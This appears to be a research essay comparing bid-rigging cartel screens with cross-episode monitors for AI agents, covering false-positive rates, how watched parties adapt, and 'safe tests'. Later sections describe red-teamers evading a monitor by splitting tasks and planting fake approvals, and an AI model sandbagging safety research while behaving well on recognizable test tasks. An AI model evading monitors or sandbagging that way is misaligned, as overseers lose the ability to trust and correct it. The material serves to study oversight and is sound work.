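With ten times the background, Brown and colleagues measured 65.8% recall for the cross-episode monitor at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. If the monitor had added unlinked scores, the larger background would have cut its separation by a factor of about three, to a little under 1, and recall at the same false-positive rate would have been about 11%. Grouping by content evidently kept most of the link between the pieces. The monitor's separation fell by about a tenth, but weaker linking need not be the cause, because separation fell by a similar amount for the per-episode monitor, which does no pooling.

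This is good evidence that the unlinked formula is too pessimistic for campaigns with recognizable content, though the simulated attacks may have been easier to group than real ones. The converted figures are approximate because the recall and false-positive rates count different things.

A small test on computer logs shows the benefit of pooling evidence when it is certain which events belong together. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) planted sets of three faint anomalies, such as access at an odd time, a new device and an unusual amount of reading. Each set affected the same person or service within a few hours. Fixed detection rules caught 25% of the sets. A method that added up evidence for each person or service, giving more weight to rarer events, caught 70% at 30 false alarms a day. In theory, combining three equal signals gives one that is √3, or about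 1.7, times as strong as each alone.

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested much larger groups. It simulated populations of 10 to 10,000 identities, controlled by scripts rather than AI agents, that each sent three valid requests to an online service. In the attack scenarios, the requests together mapped out what the service would reveal. One detector, which added up weak evidence over time, was ineffective with 10 or 100 identities. It caught 31.4% of attacks with 1,000 identities and 85.7% with 10,000, with no false alarms at the largest size.

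That improvement fits the formula. In most of the attack scenarios the whole population took part, so the number of pieces grew with the traffic and the expected signal grew as √N. The researchers also marked where each run began and ended, which gave the detector a link that a real service would have to find. But another cumulative detector caught 52.9% of attacks at 100 identities, 34.3% at 1,000 and 57.1% at 10,000, so having more identities doesn't reliably help detection.

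All these calculations assume that harmful pieces raise the score at least slightly. One detector in the study caught every attack of the two types it had learned from but only 3% of attacks of five new types. The detector that did well with 10,000 identities caught 21.5% of attacks across the five new types. Tavakkoli and colleagues point out that if attack traffic as a whole has the same observable distribution as benign traffic, no detector can do better than chance, even one that pools all the evidence.

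### What a provider could measure

A provider could check part of the theory without any confirmed campaigns. It would average the suspicion scores of ordinary episodes in groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and measure how much the averages vary at each group size. If the scores are independent and the baseline is stable, the standard deviation of the averages should fall from 0.1 to 0.03 to 0.01. If it stops falling at 0.03, pooling more than about 1,000 episodes adds almost nothing.

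Testing whether finer splitting keeps the total shift, H, constant, reduces it or increases it would require staged plans. Testers could carry out the same harmless stand-in for a plan in 4, 16 and 64 pieces, with matched innocent tasks for comparison, and measure H each time.

The most direct test would place these staged plans in real traffic and increase the background from 10 to 100 to 1,000 times the size of the plan. If each tenfold increase cuts the separation by a factor of about three, the monitor is failing to link the plan's pieces, whereas nearly level separation means it is still linking them. The test should include plans written by people who did not help build the monitor. It should also include plans whose pieces share no file names, addresses or distinctive wording, because the theory predicts that pooling will fail on these first.

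## How often screens and monitors flag the innocent

An overseer can usually catch more split plans by lowering the threshold for suspicion, but this also flags more innocent people and agents. When real cases are rare, even a fairly accurate screen can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

Suppose an authority screens 1,000 firms, of which 50 (5%) belong to cartels, and the screen is right 90% of the time about guilty and innocent firms alike. It flags 45 of the 50 cartel members and 95 of the 950 honest firms. Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. In general, if π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

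πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by r/f. In the example, r/f is 9, so a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19. If only 1% of firms were guilty, about 8% of the same screen's flags would be correct.

### Tests on balanced samples

Researchers often test a screen on equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases, so that both kinds count equally in training. Imhof and Wallimann did this with groups of three firms in Japan, Switzerland and Italy, and classified about 90% of the groups correctly. They conclude that a flagged firm has a 90% chance of belonging to a cartel, but that would be true only if about half of all cases were guilty.

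Before balancing, their Italian data contained 1,474 groups of cartel members and 21,340 groups of honest competitors. At its reported error rates, their best method on this data would flag about 1,325 of the cartel groups and 2,070 of the honest ones, so 39% of the flags would be correct. The honest groups came from only 75 firms, so the average honest firm belonged to about 850 groups and would appear in more than 80 flagged ones. An authority that suspected every member of a flagged group would probably suspect all 75 honest firms.

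### Error rates of bid-rigging screens

To measure both kinds of error, researchers need cases they already know to be guilty or innocent. They usually take the guilty cases from convicted cartels and the innocent ones from the same markets after the cartels collapsed.

Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, applied Bajari and Ye's two tests for bid-rigging to the Ticino road builders. He compared 133 pairs of firms from the cartel years with 47 from the period afterwards. All the firms had colluded during the cartel, so each pair from those years that passed was a miss. At the significance level he used, about one honest pair in 20 should fail each test by chance.

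The independence test, which looks for unexplained correlation between two firms' bids, flagged 11% of the colluding pairs and 15% of the pairs from the later period. The exchangeability test, which compares how the two firms respond to costs, flagged 32% of the colluding pairs and 9% of the later ones. The later figures are uncertain because Imhof had only 224 bids from that period and the market was still adjusting.

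The independence test did so badly partly because negative and positive correlations cancelled out. In the 12 tenders where one of two particular firms was the chosen winner and the other covered for it, the correlation between their unexplained bids was −0.89. In the 50 tenders where both covered for someone else, it was +0.35. Over all 62 tenders it was −0.06, which looks like honest competition. When Imhof used only tenders that one of the two firms had won, the test flagged 69% of the colluding pairs. But he did not run this version on the later tenders, and it might flag many honest pairs too, because every tender in such a sample pairs a low bid from one firm with a higher bid from the other, which alone pushes the correlation down.

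The simple Swiss rule flags a tender if its bids are close together but the lowest stands apart. In Ticino, Wallimann and colleagues found that it caught 85% of the rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 15% of the later ones. But the rule's thresholds came partly from the Ticino cartel. On tenders from the See-Gaster and Graubünden cartels, its false-positive rate was about 10%, but it caught only 33% of the rigged tenders when all the bidders were cartel members, and 9% to 15% when outsiders also bid. At 9%, it flagged rigged tenders slightly less often than honest ones, so a flag was not evidence of rigging.

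Their random forest recovered most of the lost recall but produced more wrong flags. The most complete version caught 83% of the tenders in which everyone colluded and flagged 17% of the honest ones. When outsiders were present, the results depended on how many cartel members took part. In a sample that included tenders with as few as two members, recall was 71% and the false-positive rate was 35%. In tenders with at least six members, recall was 87% and the false-positive rate was 19%.

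The last column of the table applies the formula above to a base rate of 5%.

| Screen and data | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags at a 5% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Either of Bajari and Ye's tests, Ticino pairs | 40% | 23% | 8% |
| Simple rule, Ticino tenders | 85% | 15% | 23% |
| Simple rule, later Swiss cartels, no outsiders | 33% | 10% | 15% |
| Simple rule, later Swiss cartels, with outsiders | 9–15% | 10% | 4–7% |
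| Random forest, later Swiss cartels, no outsiders | 83% | 17% | 21% |
| Random forest, later Swiss cartels, with outsiders | 71–87% | 19–35% | 9–20% |
| Groups of three firms, Switzerland | 90% | 9% | 35% |
| Groups of three firms, Italy | 90% | 10% | 33% |
| Groups of three firms, Okinawa in Japan | 95% | 7% | 42% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since 5% of tenders is not the same as 5% of pairs or groups. Even so, fewer than half of each screen's flags would be correct. The screens that look at groups of three firms do best, and in Switzerland and Italy they had a lot of evidence. The average Swiss cartel group had bid together in 45 tenders.

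The Okinawa result is harder to interpret because those groups had bid together only three or four times on average. The honest contracts there also date from after the prefecture began inviting more firms and stopped telling them who else was invited, so the algorithm may have learned to recognize the new rules as well as the absence of a cartel.

### Unfamiliar cartels and countries

Most of these studies train a screen on some tenders from a cartel and test it on others from the same cartel. An authority looking for unknown cartels has a harder task. *Public procurement cartels* (Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder it is, using 73 proven cartels from Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden.

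They counted the 6,548 contracts that convicted firms won during their cartels as rigged, and the 9,068 that the same firms won afterwards as honest. Most of the records lacked losing bids, so the researchers could not use screens based on the spread of bids. They relied instead on the number of bids, the price relative to the buyer's estimate, subcontracting, joint bids, and how many buyers and markets each firm served. They also checked prices against Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in many kinds of data. The table shows how their random forest performed when they held out different parts of the data for testing.

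| Held back for the test | Accuracy | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random contracts | 84.0% | 0.90 | 11.5% |
| Whole cartels | 71.6% | 0.66 | 43.2% |
| Whole countries | 69.2% | 0.58 | 19.8% |

When they trained and tested on a single cartel, accuracy reached 97%.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen rigged contract gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Performance declines much more steeply by AUC than by accuracy. Accuracy overstates performance here because a rule that labeled every contract honest would be right about 58% of them. If the 69.2% is an average over the seven countries, the same rule would score 63%. The false-positive rate is lower for unseen countries than for unseen cartels, but with an AUC of 0.58 the model barely distinguished rigged contracts from honest ones.

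The gap between 97% and about 70% suggests that much of what a model learns from one cartel is specific to that cartel. This can include the firms' sector and size, and whatever else changed in the year the cartel ended. Cartels also differ in how they cheat. Some members stay out of tenders and others submit cover bids, so the model gave high scores both to firms facing very few bids and to firms facing very many. A model that fits one cartel well can still help investigators find more of that cartel's contracts, but its error rates there are a poor guide to its error rates in another market.

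In Imhof and Wallimann's data, the typical coefficient of variation of bids was 3.4% for Swiss cartel groups and 3.2% for honest groups in Okinawa, so a threshold set to catch cartels in Switzerland would flag an ordinary honest group in Japan. They recommend looking for a change relative to the local norm, such as a fall by half, because rigging reduced the spread by a factor of two or three in all three countries they studied.

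Fazekas and colleagues then scored about 3.3 million contracts of unknown status. The average score was 44%, and about 41% scored above 50%. They conclude that roughly a third of the contracts went to firms engaged in potentially collusive behavior.

These figures are weak evidence of how common cartels are. In the training data, 42% of the contracts were rigged, and a model's scores tend to reflect that share. If only 5% of contracts are really rigged, a score of 64%, which the top third of contracts exceeded, would correspond to a probability of about 11%. Even if there were no cartels at all, a model that wrongly flags 43% of honest contracts when applied to unfamiliar cartels could flag about as many contracts as this one did. The scores may still be useful for deciding which markets to examine first.

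Some of the apparent false positives may be real collusion, since a convicted firm can collude again. There are probably errors in the other direction too. Fazekas and colleagues counted every contract a convicted firm won during its cartel as rigged, whatever the product, and the firm may have won some of them honestly.

### Innocent explanations for suspicious bids

The Swiss authority's screening project, which led to the See-Gaster case, faced these problems in a market where nobody yet knew of a cartel. *Screening for Bid-rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2017) describes how the project worked. The data covered 282 road-building tenders from one canton between 2004 and 2010, with about 1,500 bids from 138 firms. The spread of bids over time looked normal in the market as a whole, but the simple rule flagged 80 tenders, or 28%.

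One innocent explanation for a flag was that few firms had bid. For smaller contracts, the canton could invite a handful of firms instead of holding an open tender. The rule flagged 43% of the tenders by invitation and 13% of the open ones. The difference could arise because collusion is easier among a few known rivals, but a small number of bids can also look suspicious by chance. If three honest bids fall at random within some range, the gap between the lowest two is large enough to meet the rule's second condition 59% of the time.

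Imhof and colleagues checked whether the number of bidders explained the flags. Across all the tenders, bids were somewhat closer together when there were fewer of them (correlation 0.27). The correlation almost vanished when they removed the 80 flagged tenders, which they took as a sign that the number of bidders was not the cause. The check is weaker than it looks because most of the flagged tenders had few bidders and closely spaced bids, so removing them would reduce the correlation whatever the reason for the pattern.

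Shared costs are another innocent cause of similar bids. If all the firms in a valley buy asphalt from the same plant, their estimates will be similar and so will their bids. But an authority can't simply excuse such markets, because similar costs also make a cartel easier to run, according to the OECD.

Joint bids are ambiguous too. Consortia won 78 of the 282 tenders, and two small firms may legitimately share a job that neither could do alone. But when two members of the See-Gaster cartel badly wanted the same contract, they sometimes formed a consortium, and the other members submitted bids meant to lose. The tender record looks the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out whether each firm could have done the work by itself.

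Patterns flagged by a cartel screen can point to a different offense. Fazekas and colleagues note that a tender with only one bid can result from corruption, when a buyer favors a well-connected supplier and shuts out the rest. Flagging that tender as a sign of a cartel would misidentify the offense, but the tender would still need investigating.

### From flags to proof

Imhof and colleagues next looked for firms that kept appearing in flagged tenders, and found 17 that had bid in at least a tenth of them. Stricter thresholds reduced the number of flagged tenders from 80 to 65 and then 38, but the list of 17 firms stayed the same. These firms may recur only because they bid often, since an honest firm that bids often will also appear in many flagged tenders.

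Counting which of the 17 firms bid together was more informative. One firm had bid in 17 flagged tenders and had met the same rival in 16 of them. From such counts, the researchers isolated six firms whose flagged bids were concentrated in one region, partly cut off by hills. The six had submitted 91% of the bids in the 21 flagged tenders there and had won nearly all of those tenders. Five of them had won between three and five each, which would fit an agreement to take turns. Contracts in this region did not differ significantly in size from those elsewhere, and the number of bidders was similar, so neither explained the pattern.

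Some of the researchers' tests overlap, although they call them mutually reinforcing. They plotted the six firms' bids against each other and found hardly any tenders in which two of the firms both bid low. They admit that this was partly to be expected, because they had selected tenders with a large gap between the two lowest bids. The evidence about who met whom, and where, adds more because the original rule did not use it.

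None of this proved an agreement. The authority then investigated the six firms and found the proof when it searched their premises. It eventually sanctioned all six, along with the two that the analysis had missed. According to Wallimann and colleagues, the authority showed that the cartel had discussed more than 400 contracts and tried to rig at least 200. Two of the eight firms had applied for leniency, two settled and four appealed.

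The authority therefore confirmed its suspicion of all six firms. This result is much better than the simple rule's error rates would suggest, and the narrowing from 138 firms to six probably explains most of the difference. But a single success can't establish a false-positive rate. Imhof and colleagues also found another group of firms with a weaker pattern but do not report whether those firms were colluding.

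### Screening programs elsewhere

Few other programs can be followed this closely, because authorities rarely publish how often their screens succeed, according to the OECD, and many keep the screens secret. In a 2016 survey, 15 of 27 authorities did some screening. Interest has grown since, partly because applications for leniency fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020, so authorities can no longer count on as many confessions.

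Brazil now routinely uses a tool called Cérebro to look for bid rigging. It searches for cover bids, turn-taking, stable market shares and losing bidders who seem to serve no purpose. The OECD credits it with uncovering cartels, but its description of the tool does not include how many flags it took to find them.

South Korea has a Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System. Britain had a tool called Screening for Cartels, which was hampered because procurement data was scattered among many buyers. Colombia, Singapore and the Spanish region of Catalonia were still developing screens in 2022. Outsiders can judge such tools only if an authority publishes the number of flags and what became of them. Counts of cases opened and proved are not enough, because they leave out the flags that led nowhere.

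Authorities also use screens where false positives matter less. They may run one after a complaint, to see whether the bids fit the allegation, or use the results to decide which weak cases to close. The base rate is much higher after a complaint. If half of all complaints were well founded and a screen was right 90% of the time, 90% of its flags would be correct.

### Repeated flags and second checks

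An overseer can wrongly suspect fewer innocent parties, even with the same screen, by waiting for several flags before acting. Suppose a screen flags 10% of an honest firm's tenders and 33% of a cartel member's, as the simple rule did in the later Swiss cases. If 5% of firms are guilty and the authority acts on one flag from one tender, about 15% of its suspects are guilty. If it instead examines 20 tenders per firm and acts only on six or more flags, it suspects about 1% of honest firms and 70% of cartel members, so about 77% of its suspects are guilty.

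That calculation assumes that an honest firm's flags are independent. Requiring repeated flags rules out most firms that were flagged by chance, but not those with a lasting innocent reason for being flagged. Suppose one honest firm in 20 works in a niche with so few bidders that the screen flags half its tenders. Nearly all of these firms will collect six flags, and the share of suspects who are guilty falls from 77% to 38%. Checks for few bidders and shared costs therefore matter even after dozens of flags.

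Waiting for several flags also delays action. A cartel member with a 33% chance of a flag per tender needs about 18 tenders to collect six flags. The delay may be acceptable for diffuse sandbagging, because the harm builds up slowly and each task provides more evidence. But the ransom scheme might consist of two conversations, so an overseer who waited for a third flag would never act.

A second check gives an answer sooner. In the example of 1,000 firms, suppose a reviewer examines the 140 flagged firms, keeps 80% of the guilty ones and clears 90% of the innocent ones. That leaves 36 cartel members and about 10 honest firms, so nearly 80% of the remaining suspects are guilty, but overall recall falls from 90% to 72%. Imhof and Wallimann suggest a similar procedure, in which an authority first screens tenders and then screens groups of the firms that bid in the suspicious ones. Its gain would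 be smaller than in the example, because both screens measure the spread of many of the same bids and would tend to make the same mistakes.

The amount of evidence required for a flag should depend on what happens next. Imhof and colleagues combined two conditions from the start because a flag might lead to a search of a firm's offices. A company that responds to a flag only by asking an employee to read a transcript can tolerate far more wrong flags, though each one still takes time and exposes somebody's work.

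### Wrongful refusals by AI monitors

Monitors for AI agents have much lower false-positive rates than bid-rigging screens, but they are applied to far more cases. In one test, Brown and colleagues' cross-episode monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns and refused 1.47% of benign conversations. At that rate, a million benign conversations would produce 14,700 wrongful refusals. If 100 campaigns were hidden among them, the monitor would catch about 66, with about 220 wrongful refusals for each campaign caught.

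The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because recall here counts campaigns and the false-positive rate counts conversations. A fairer figure to compare with recall is the chance that an innocent project gets at least one refusal, which is 36% for a project that needs 30 conversations if errors are independent. But the errors are likely to fall mainly on people such as security engineers, whose honest work resembles an attack. Their chance of a refusal could be much higher than 36%, while the chance for most customers is probably lower.

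The measured false-alarm rate depends as much on the choice of innocent cases as on the monitor. Every judge in Azarafrooz's experiment raised more false alarms on innocent work that resembled an attack than on ordinary work. A provider that tests its monitor only on typical traffic will therefore underestimate how often it refuses innocent customers whose work resembles an attack.

Brown and colleagues' 1.47% is the rate after a second model has read the suspicious requests and decided which to refuse. A provider could also add a human reviewer, but only after the user has received an answer. Reviews at that point can be stricter. If 1% of a million checked exchanges were flagged, a second stage as strict as Anthropic's would reduce the 10,000 flags to 500. A team that reads 50 records a week would still need ten weeks to review them.

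Providers can measure false positives more easily than competition authorities can. If nearly all of a provider's traffic is innocent, the share of conversations that a monitor flags is close to its false-positive rate, so the provider can measure that rate daily without knowing which flags are correct. An authority can't do this in a market where cartels may have rigged a large share of the tenders. A provider could also break the rate down by customer type and project length to see whether the same innocent people keep getting refused.

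## What the watched do once they know about the screen

Researchers usually measure a screen's error rates on past cases, in which the parties didn't know about the screen. Parties who know about it might stop misbehaving, or they might change only what the screen measures. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) tested this by telling some Japanese construction firms that their bids looked rigged.

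### Letters to 107 Japanese builders

The firms bid for work from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation, which awards about 9,000 construction contracts a year. Each bidder submits a price and a proposal, and the ministry scores the proposal for quality. The bidder with the highest ratio of quality score to price wins, as long as its price is not above a secret reserve price.

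Kawai and Nakabayashi's price test compares the prices of bidders who nearly tie on this ratio of quality points to price. When honest bidders nearly tie, luck decides who wins, so narrow winners and narrow losers should ask the same price on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cartel has chosen a firm with 120 quality points to win at a price of 100, a ratio of 1.20. A member with 150 points must then ask more than 125 to lose. If it asks 126, its ratio is 1.19, so it loses narrowly while asking 26% more than the winner. In auctions involving the paving company Nippo, narrow losers asked 3.7% more than the winners before a cartel investigation and 0.2% more afterwards. A companion score test checks whether bidders with nearly equal prices also have matching ratios.

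The researchers applied both tests to just over 4,000 firms, and 1,143 failed at least one at the 5% level. They then looked at a chart for each of these firms and kept the 240 with the clearest patterns. They estimate that fewer than 2% of the 240 were honest, assuming their visual check worked at least as well as choosing the firms with the strongest test results.

Firms that often bid together could influence one another, so Kawai and Nakabayashi sorted the 240 firms into 26 groups, paired the groups, and randomly chose one from each pair. In February 2019, they sent letters to the 107 firms in the chosen groups and nothing to the other 133. In each letter, they explained the tests, compared the firm's own chart with Nippo's, listed the auctions behind the firm's chart, and asked whether such screens could help the firm obey competition law.

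| Average gap | Letter: before | Letter: after | No letter: before | No letter: after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Price of narrow losers compared with winners | +2.0% | +0.3% | +1.9% | +1.4% |
| Ratio of bidders just above the lowest price, compared with the lowest bidder | −3.0% | −0.1% | −2.4% | −1.5% |

After the letters, the tests showed much less evidence of collusion among the firms that had received them. To see whether chance could explain this, Kawai and Nakabayashi recalculated the result for each of the 704 ways their procedure could have assigned the letters. The change in the price test was more extreme than under 95% of these assignments. The change in the score test was not significant on its own. About 6% of assignments gave a more extreme result for the two tests together.

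If the firms had begun to compete, prices should have fallen or proposals improved. But winning bids stayed at around 95% of the reserve price, and the winners' quality did not change significantly. However, losing firms more often bid above the reserve price, which guarantees that a bid will fail. The ministry gives such bids the lowest quality score or none, so they no longer count as near ties and the price test ignores them. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms went on colluding and hid the evidence.

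### Other readings of the experiment

The combined result of the two tests narrowly misses the usual 5% standard, so it could be due to chance. Regression to the mean is less of a concern because the comparison between the groups allows for it. The researchers chose all 240 firms for their extreme results, so both groups would tend to look more normal later.

With only 13 pairs of groups, the experiment could have missed a small fall in average prices, so some firms may have stopped colluding without the researchers noticing. It would probably have detected a fall as large as the 25–30% drop when the Ticino cartel ended.

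A third possibility is that firms became less willing to help the cartel but still didn't compete with it. A manager worried by the letter might refuse to prepare a convincing cover bid and submit a hopeless one instead. This would fit the data about as well as deliberate concealment by the whole cartel, and the ministry would pay the same high price either way.

The letters are also a weak test of what firms do when they fear punishment, because no publicity or official action accompanied them. Kawai and Nakabayashi contrast their result with earlier studies in which NASDAQ dealers and the banks that set the LIBOR interest rate changed their behavior soon after newspapers reported possible manipulation. A summary of the project in KAKEN (2020), a Japanese database of research grants, concludes that authorities need severe penalties when whole firms take part in collusion. The experiment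 supports the claim that private warnings achieve little, but it did not test severe penalties.

### Passing a test can cost money

Cartels can weaken the statistical pattern that a screen detects by varying their cover bids, letting honest outsiders take part, or rigging only some tenders. The last two cost the cartel money, since an outsider may win and an unrigged tender earns no extra profit. The See-Gaster cartel in Switzerland left some contracts to open competition, mainly because many outsiders were likely to bid, but this would also have made its bids look more normal on average.

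Harrington argued in the early 2000s that a good screen should be expensive to pass, because cartels could pass some tests at no cost. For example, a cartel could pass Bajari and Ye's independence test by working out honest bids and raising them all by the same percentage. Real cartels often failed such tests anyway, so either they were careless or they did not know anybody was checking.

To pass other tests, a cartel has to give up profit. In the 1980s, dairies in Ohio rigged bids for school milk contracts. They bid high near their plants, where they colluded, and lower in distant areas where they faced competition, so their bids fell with distance even though transport costs rose. To look honest, they would have had to charge less nearby, or bid more farther away and risk losing those contracts. A cartel can also avoid a sudden jump in prices by raising them slowly, but then it waits longer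 for its profits.

The need for discipline within a cartel is another limit on how it can adapt to a screen. In some models, members must bid in a particular pattern to stop one another from cheating, and a cartel that abandons the pattern to look honest may fall apart. Harrington also doubts that every cartel will learn how authorities detect collusion, because new cartels keep forming, knowledge may not spread between industries, and a firm that learns about a screen by being caught learns too late to evade it.

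### How a screen can help a cartel

A poorly chosen screen can even make collusion easier. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can happen in a model where firms bid in repeated tenders and an authority tests their bids at a known date.

Suppose two firms can do each job at no cost, the buyer will pay at most 1 million francs, and each firm values income from the next tender at 40% of income today. If they share the work at the maximum price forever, each expects 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.08 + … = 0.83 million. A firm that slightly undercuts its partner gets nearly 1 million from this tender, then earns nothing from later ones because of a price war. Undercutting pays better, so the cartel cannot survive.

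Now suppose the authority fines every firm in the market if the winning price changes suddenly. The firms can use this rule to enforce their agreement:

1. They agree to bid the maximum until the test.
2. If anybody undercuts, they all bid zero from then on.
3. The price collapses, every firm fails the test, and the defector pays the fine too.
4. If the expected fine is worth more than half a million francs today, undercutting no longer pays.

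The firms also need to deter undercutting at the last tender before the test, when there is no time left to punish it with a price war. They agree to lower their bids in that tender by exactly the largest amount the test allows. Any further undercutting would push the fall in price over the limit and trigger the authority's fine, which unintentionally replaces the price war as the punishment.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, a laboratory experiment by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, supports this mechanism. Fines without a leniency program made cartels rarer but raised the prices cartels charged, because subjects used the fines to punish defectors. When the experimenters paid rewards for reporting, subjects reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

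Buyers can also weaken a cartel's own punishments. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes Japanese towns that set a minimum price for bids, which limited how far a cartel could cut prices to punish a defector. In auctions where collusion was likely, bids fell and more firms entered.

### Tests that honest firms almost always pass

Ortner and colleagues' solution is to use safe tests. A test is safe if any firm that competes honestly while the authority is monitoring passes with probability at least

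1 − G(M),

where M is the number of tenders observed and G(M) shrinks to zero as M grows. This must hold in every market the authority considers possible, and whatever the other firms do. An honest firm must therefore pass even if all its rivals are colluding.

This protects defectors as well as firms that never joined a cartel. A member that leaves the agreement can compete honestly during the monitoring period and almost certainly pass, so the others can no longer threaten it with a fine. Its expected fine is at most the false-positive rate times the full fine. With a 1% rate and a fine of 10 million francs, that is still up to 100,000 francs, so a very large fine requires a very low false-positive rate.

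The main theorem shows that as the test date moves further away and the monitoring period grows, any bidding strategies firms can sustain under a safe test come arbitrarily close to strategies they could have sustained without it. A safe test therefore creates no significant new opportunities for collusion. A companion result shows that the test costs honest firms almost nothing.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible bids, costs and private signals, that all bids become public, and that each firm's costs are independent from one tender to the next, apart from changes everyone can observe. The monitoring period must grow more slowly than the time before the test, and the fine must grow with the delay to keep its present value constant. Real markets meet these conditions only roughly. The theorem is also a limit result, so it does not give the number of tenders an authority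 needs.

One of their safe tests counts how often a firm loses by a tiny margin. Let b be a firm's bid, c its cost, D(b) its chance of winning and κ the cost of preparing a bid, all as shares of the reserve price. An honest firm should not be able to gain by lowering its bid by Δ:

(b − Δ − c)D(b − Δ) ≤ (b − c)D(b).

The firm would not bid unless it expected to recover κ, so b − c must be at least κ. Together these conditions give

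D(b − Δ) − D(b) ≤ Δ/κ.

The left-hand side is the chance of losing by less than Δ. If preparing a bid costs 3% of the reserve price, an honest firm should lose by less than 0.1% in at most one tender in 30. A firm that loses this narrowly more often could win much more work by lowering its bids slightly. If the authority flags only firms that lose this narrowly in more than 10% of tenders, the proof guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1.2% over 2,000 tenders, and the true rate should be far lower.

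Ortner and colleagues also show that such a test can destroy a cartel. In their example, two identical firms would normally both bid the maximum. To pass the test, they must sometimes bid less, which lowers their future profits. The prospect of those profits kept each firm from undercutting the other, so the firms have to lower their bids again, and this repeats until almost no profit is left. The result holds for firms that are just patient enough to collude without the test, while more patient firms may adapt and keep colluding.

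Many familiar screens do not meet the definition:

| Evidence the screen looks for | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained correlation between firms' bids | Yes, if costs are independent after allowing for public information | A firm that communicates with nobody has no way to match the others |
| Firms that respond differently to costs | No | An honest firm facing a cartel bids differently from its members |
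| A sudden change in price | No | A price war affects honest bidders too |
| Close bids, or one low bid apart from the rest, in a single tender | No | The flag covers every bidder in the tender |
| Losing bids that ignore costs | No, but probably harmless | A defector can always choose bids that follow its costs |

An authority can still use an unsafe screen to narrow its search if it flags only firms that also fail a safe test, because the combination is safe. Flagging firms that fail either of two safe tests is also safe.

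The theory implies that a safe test should rarely flag anyone. Cartels that can't pass will dissolve, and those that survive will have adjusted their bids to pass. So an authority can't judge a safe test by counting its flags, and a lack of flags doesn't prove the market is honest.

### Evidence that cartels adapt

Ortner and colleagues looked for signs of adaptation in about 400 auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. Very few firms won or lost narrowly, and few winning bids were near the reserve price. A cartel trying to avoid screens for closely spaced bids might produce this pattern. But the gap between winning and losing bids would expose the cartel to the missing-bids test, which is also safe.

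This evidence is only suggestive, since the researchers did not compare bids before and after an authority introduced a screen. They acknowledge that a cartel might also leave such gaps when a mediator coordinates its bids, and Swiss cartels left them to keep buyers from choosing the runner-up. The Japanese letters are stronger evidence of adaptation because they went to randomly chosen firms. Ortner and colleagues also cite studies in which companies kept mergers just below the size that would attract a regulator's attention.

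The paper has not become the settled account of screening. Ortner's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) still listed it as a working paper in April 2025, although journals have published several of the tests it relies on.

In both Japanese cases, the bids that helped firms pass one screen made them look suspicious on another. Hopeless losing bids and an unexplained gap below the losing bids are both well-known warning signs of collusion. Using several screens therefore makes adaptation harder, as long as honest firms can pass them all.

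### What a safe test for AI agents would require

The theorem does not apply directly to AI agents, because an instance of a model does not pay fines. The definition of a safe test is still useful, since an honest agent or customer should pass the test regardless of the task or what others do.

Brown and colleagues' monitor does not meet this standard, since it may refuse an honest request partly because strangers have made similar ones. Retraining a whole model after some of its instances misbehave has a similar problem, because it also changes any instance that refused to join the plan.

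An overseer can assume that firms seek profit more reliably than it can assume anything about how honest agents behave, because training can leave a model with odd habits unrelated to any harmful plan. The overseer may also lack an honest comparison group. If every instance of a model has the same hidden aim, comparing some instances with others may reveal nothing.

An overseer could establish a baseline by giving the same task to two fresh instances and tossing a coin to decide which is told it is safety research and which is told it is ordinary work. If the description makes no difference, each version should do worse in about half of the pairs whose results differ. In 100 such pairs, the probability that the safety version would do worse 63 or more times is only 0.6%.

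This comparison works even if instances tend to make the same mistakes, because the overseer tosses a separate coin for each pair. Kawai and Nakabayashi used the same reasoning when they recalculated their results for other ways of assigning the letters.

The test is reliable only if an honest agent should ignore the description. An honest agent might reasonably take more care over safety research, for example, and so finish fewer tasks in the time allowed. The overseer would need descriptions that change neither the correct answer nor the appropriate level of care.

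Like Harrington's better screens, this test could make a model sacrifice something to pass dishonestly. To keep sandbagging on safety research and still pass, the model would have to do equally badly on ordinary work, where customers and staff are likely to complain. But if it could recognize the test tasks, it could avoid that sacrifice by behaving well on those alone. The overseer should therefore draw the tasks from real work and keep the two instances from communicating.

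### Two months of attacks on a monitor

The most direct evidence about adaptation to a cross-episode monitor comes from Brown and colleagues. Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the system, making more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities. They had more information than real attackers usually would, because they could see the monitor's suspicion scores and how it grouped their requests. They could also reset its memory and start again.

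The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Differences in wording could split one campaign across neighboring clusters, which delayed review of the combined evidence. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by letting the monitor combine related clusters, discard duplicates and rank entries by suspicion.

The monitor caught 82% of 644 sessions in which the attackers planted false information, such as fake approvals, to mislead the reviewing model. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation, though with so few sessions the true rate could be as low as about 88%. These figures come from attacks on a system that was still changing, and Brown and colleagues do not report a new test of the final version by people who had not worked on the earlier ones.

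The attackers also left evidence by repeatedly trying variants of an attack under new identities. This helped the monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks as well as split plans. More material from the same conversation helped at first, but the flagging rate stopped rising after a few thousand tokens.

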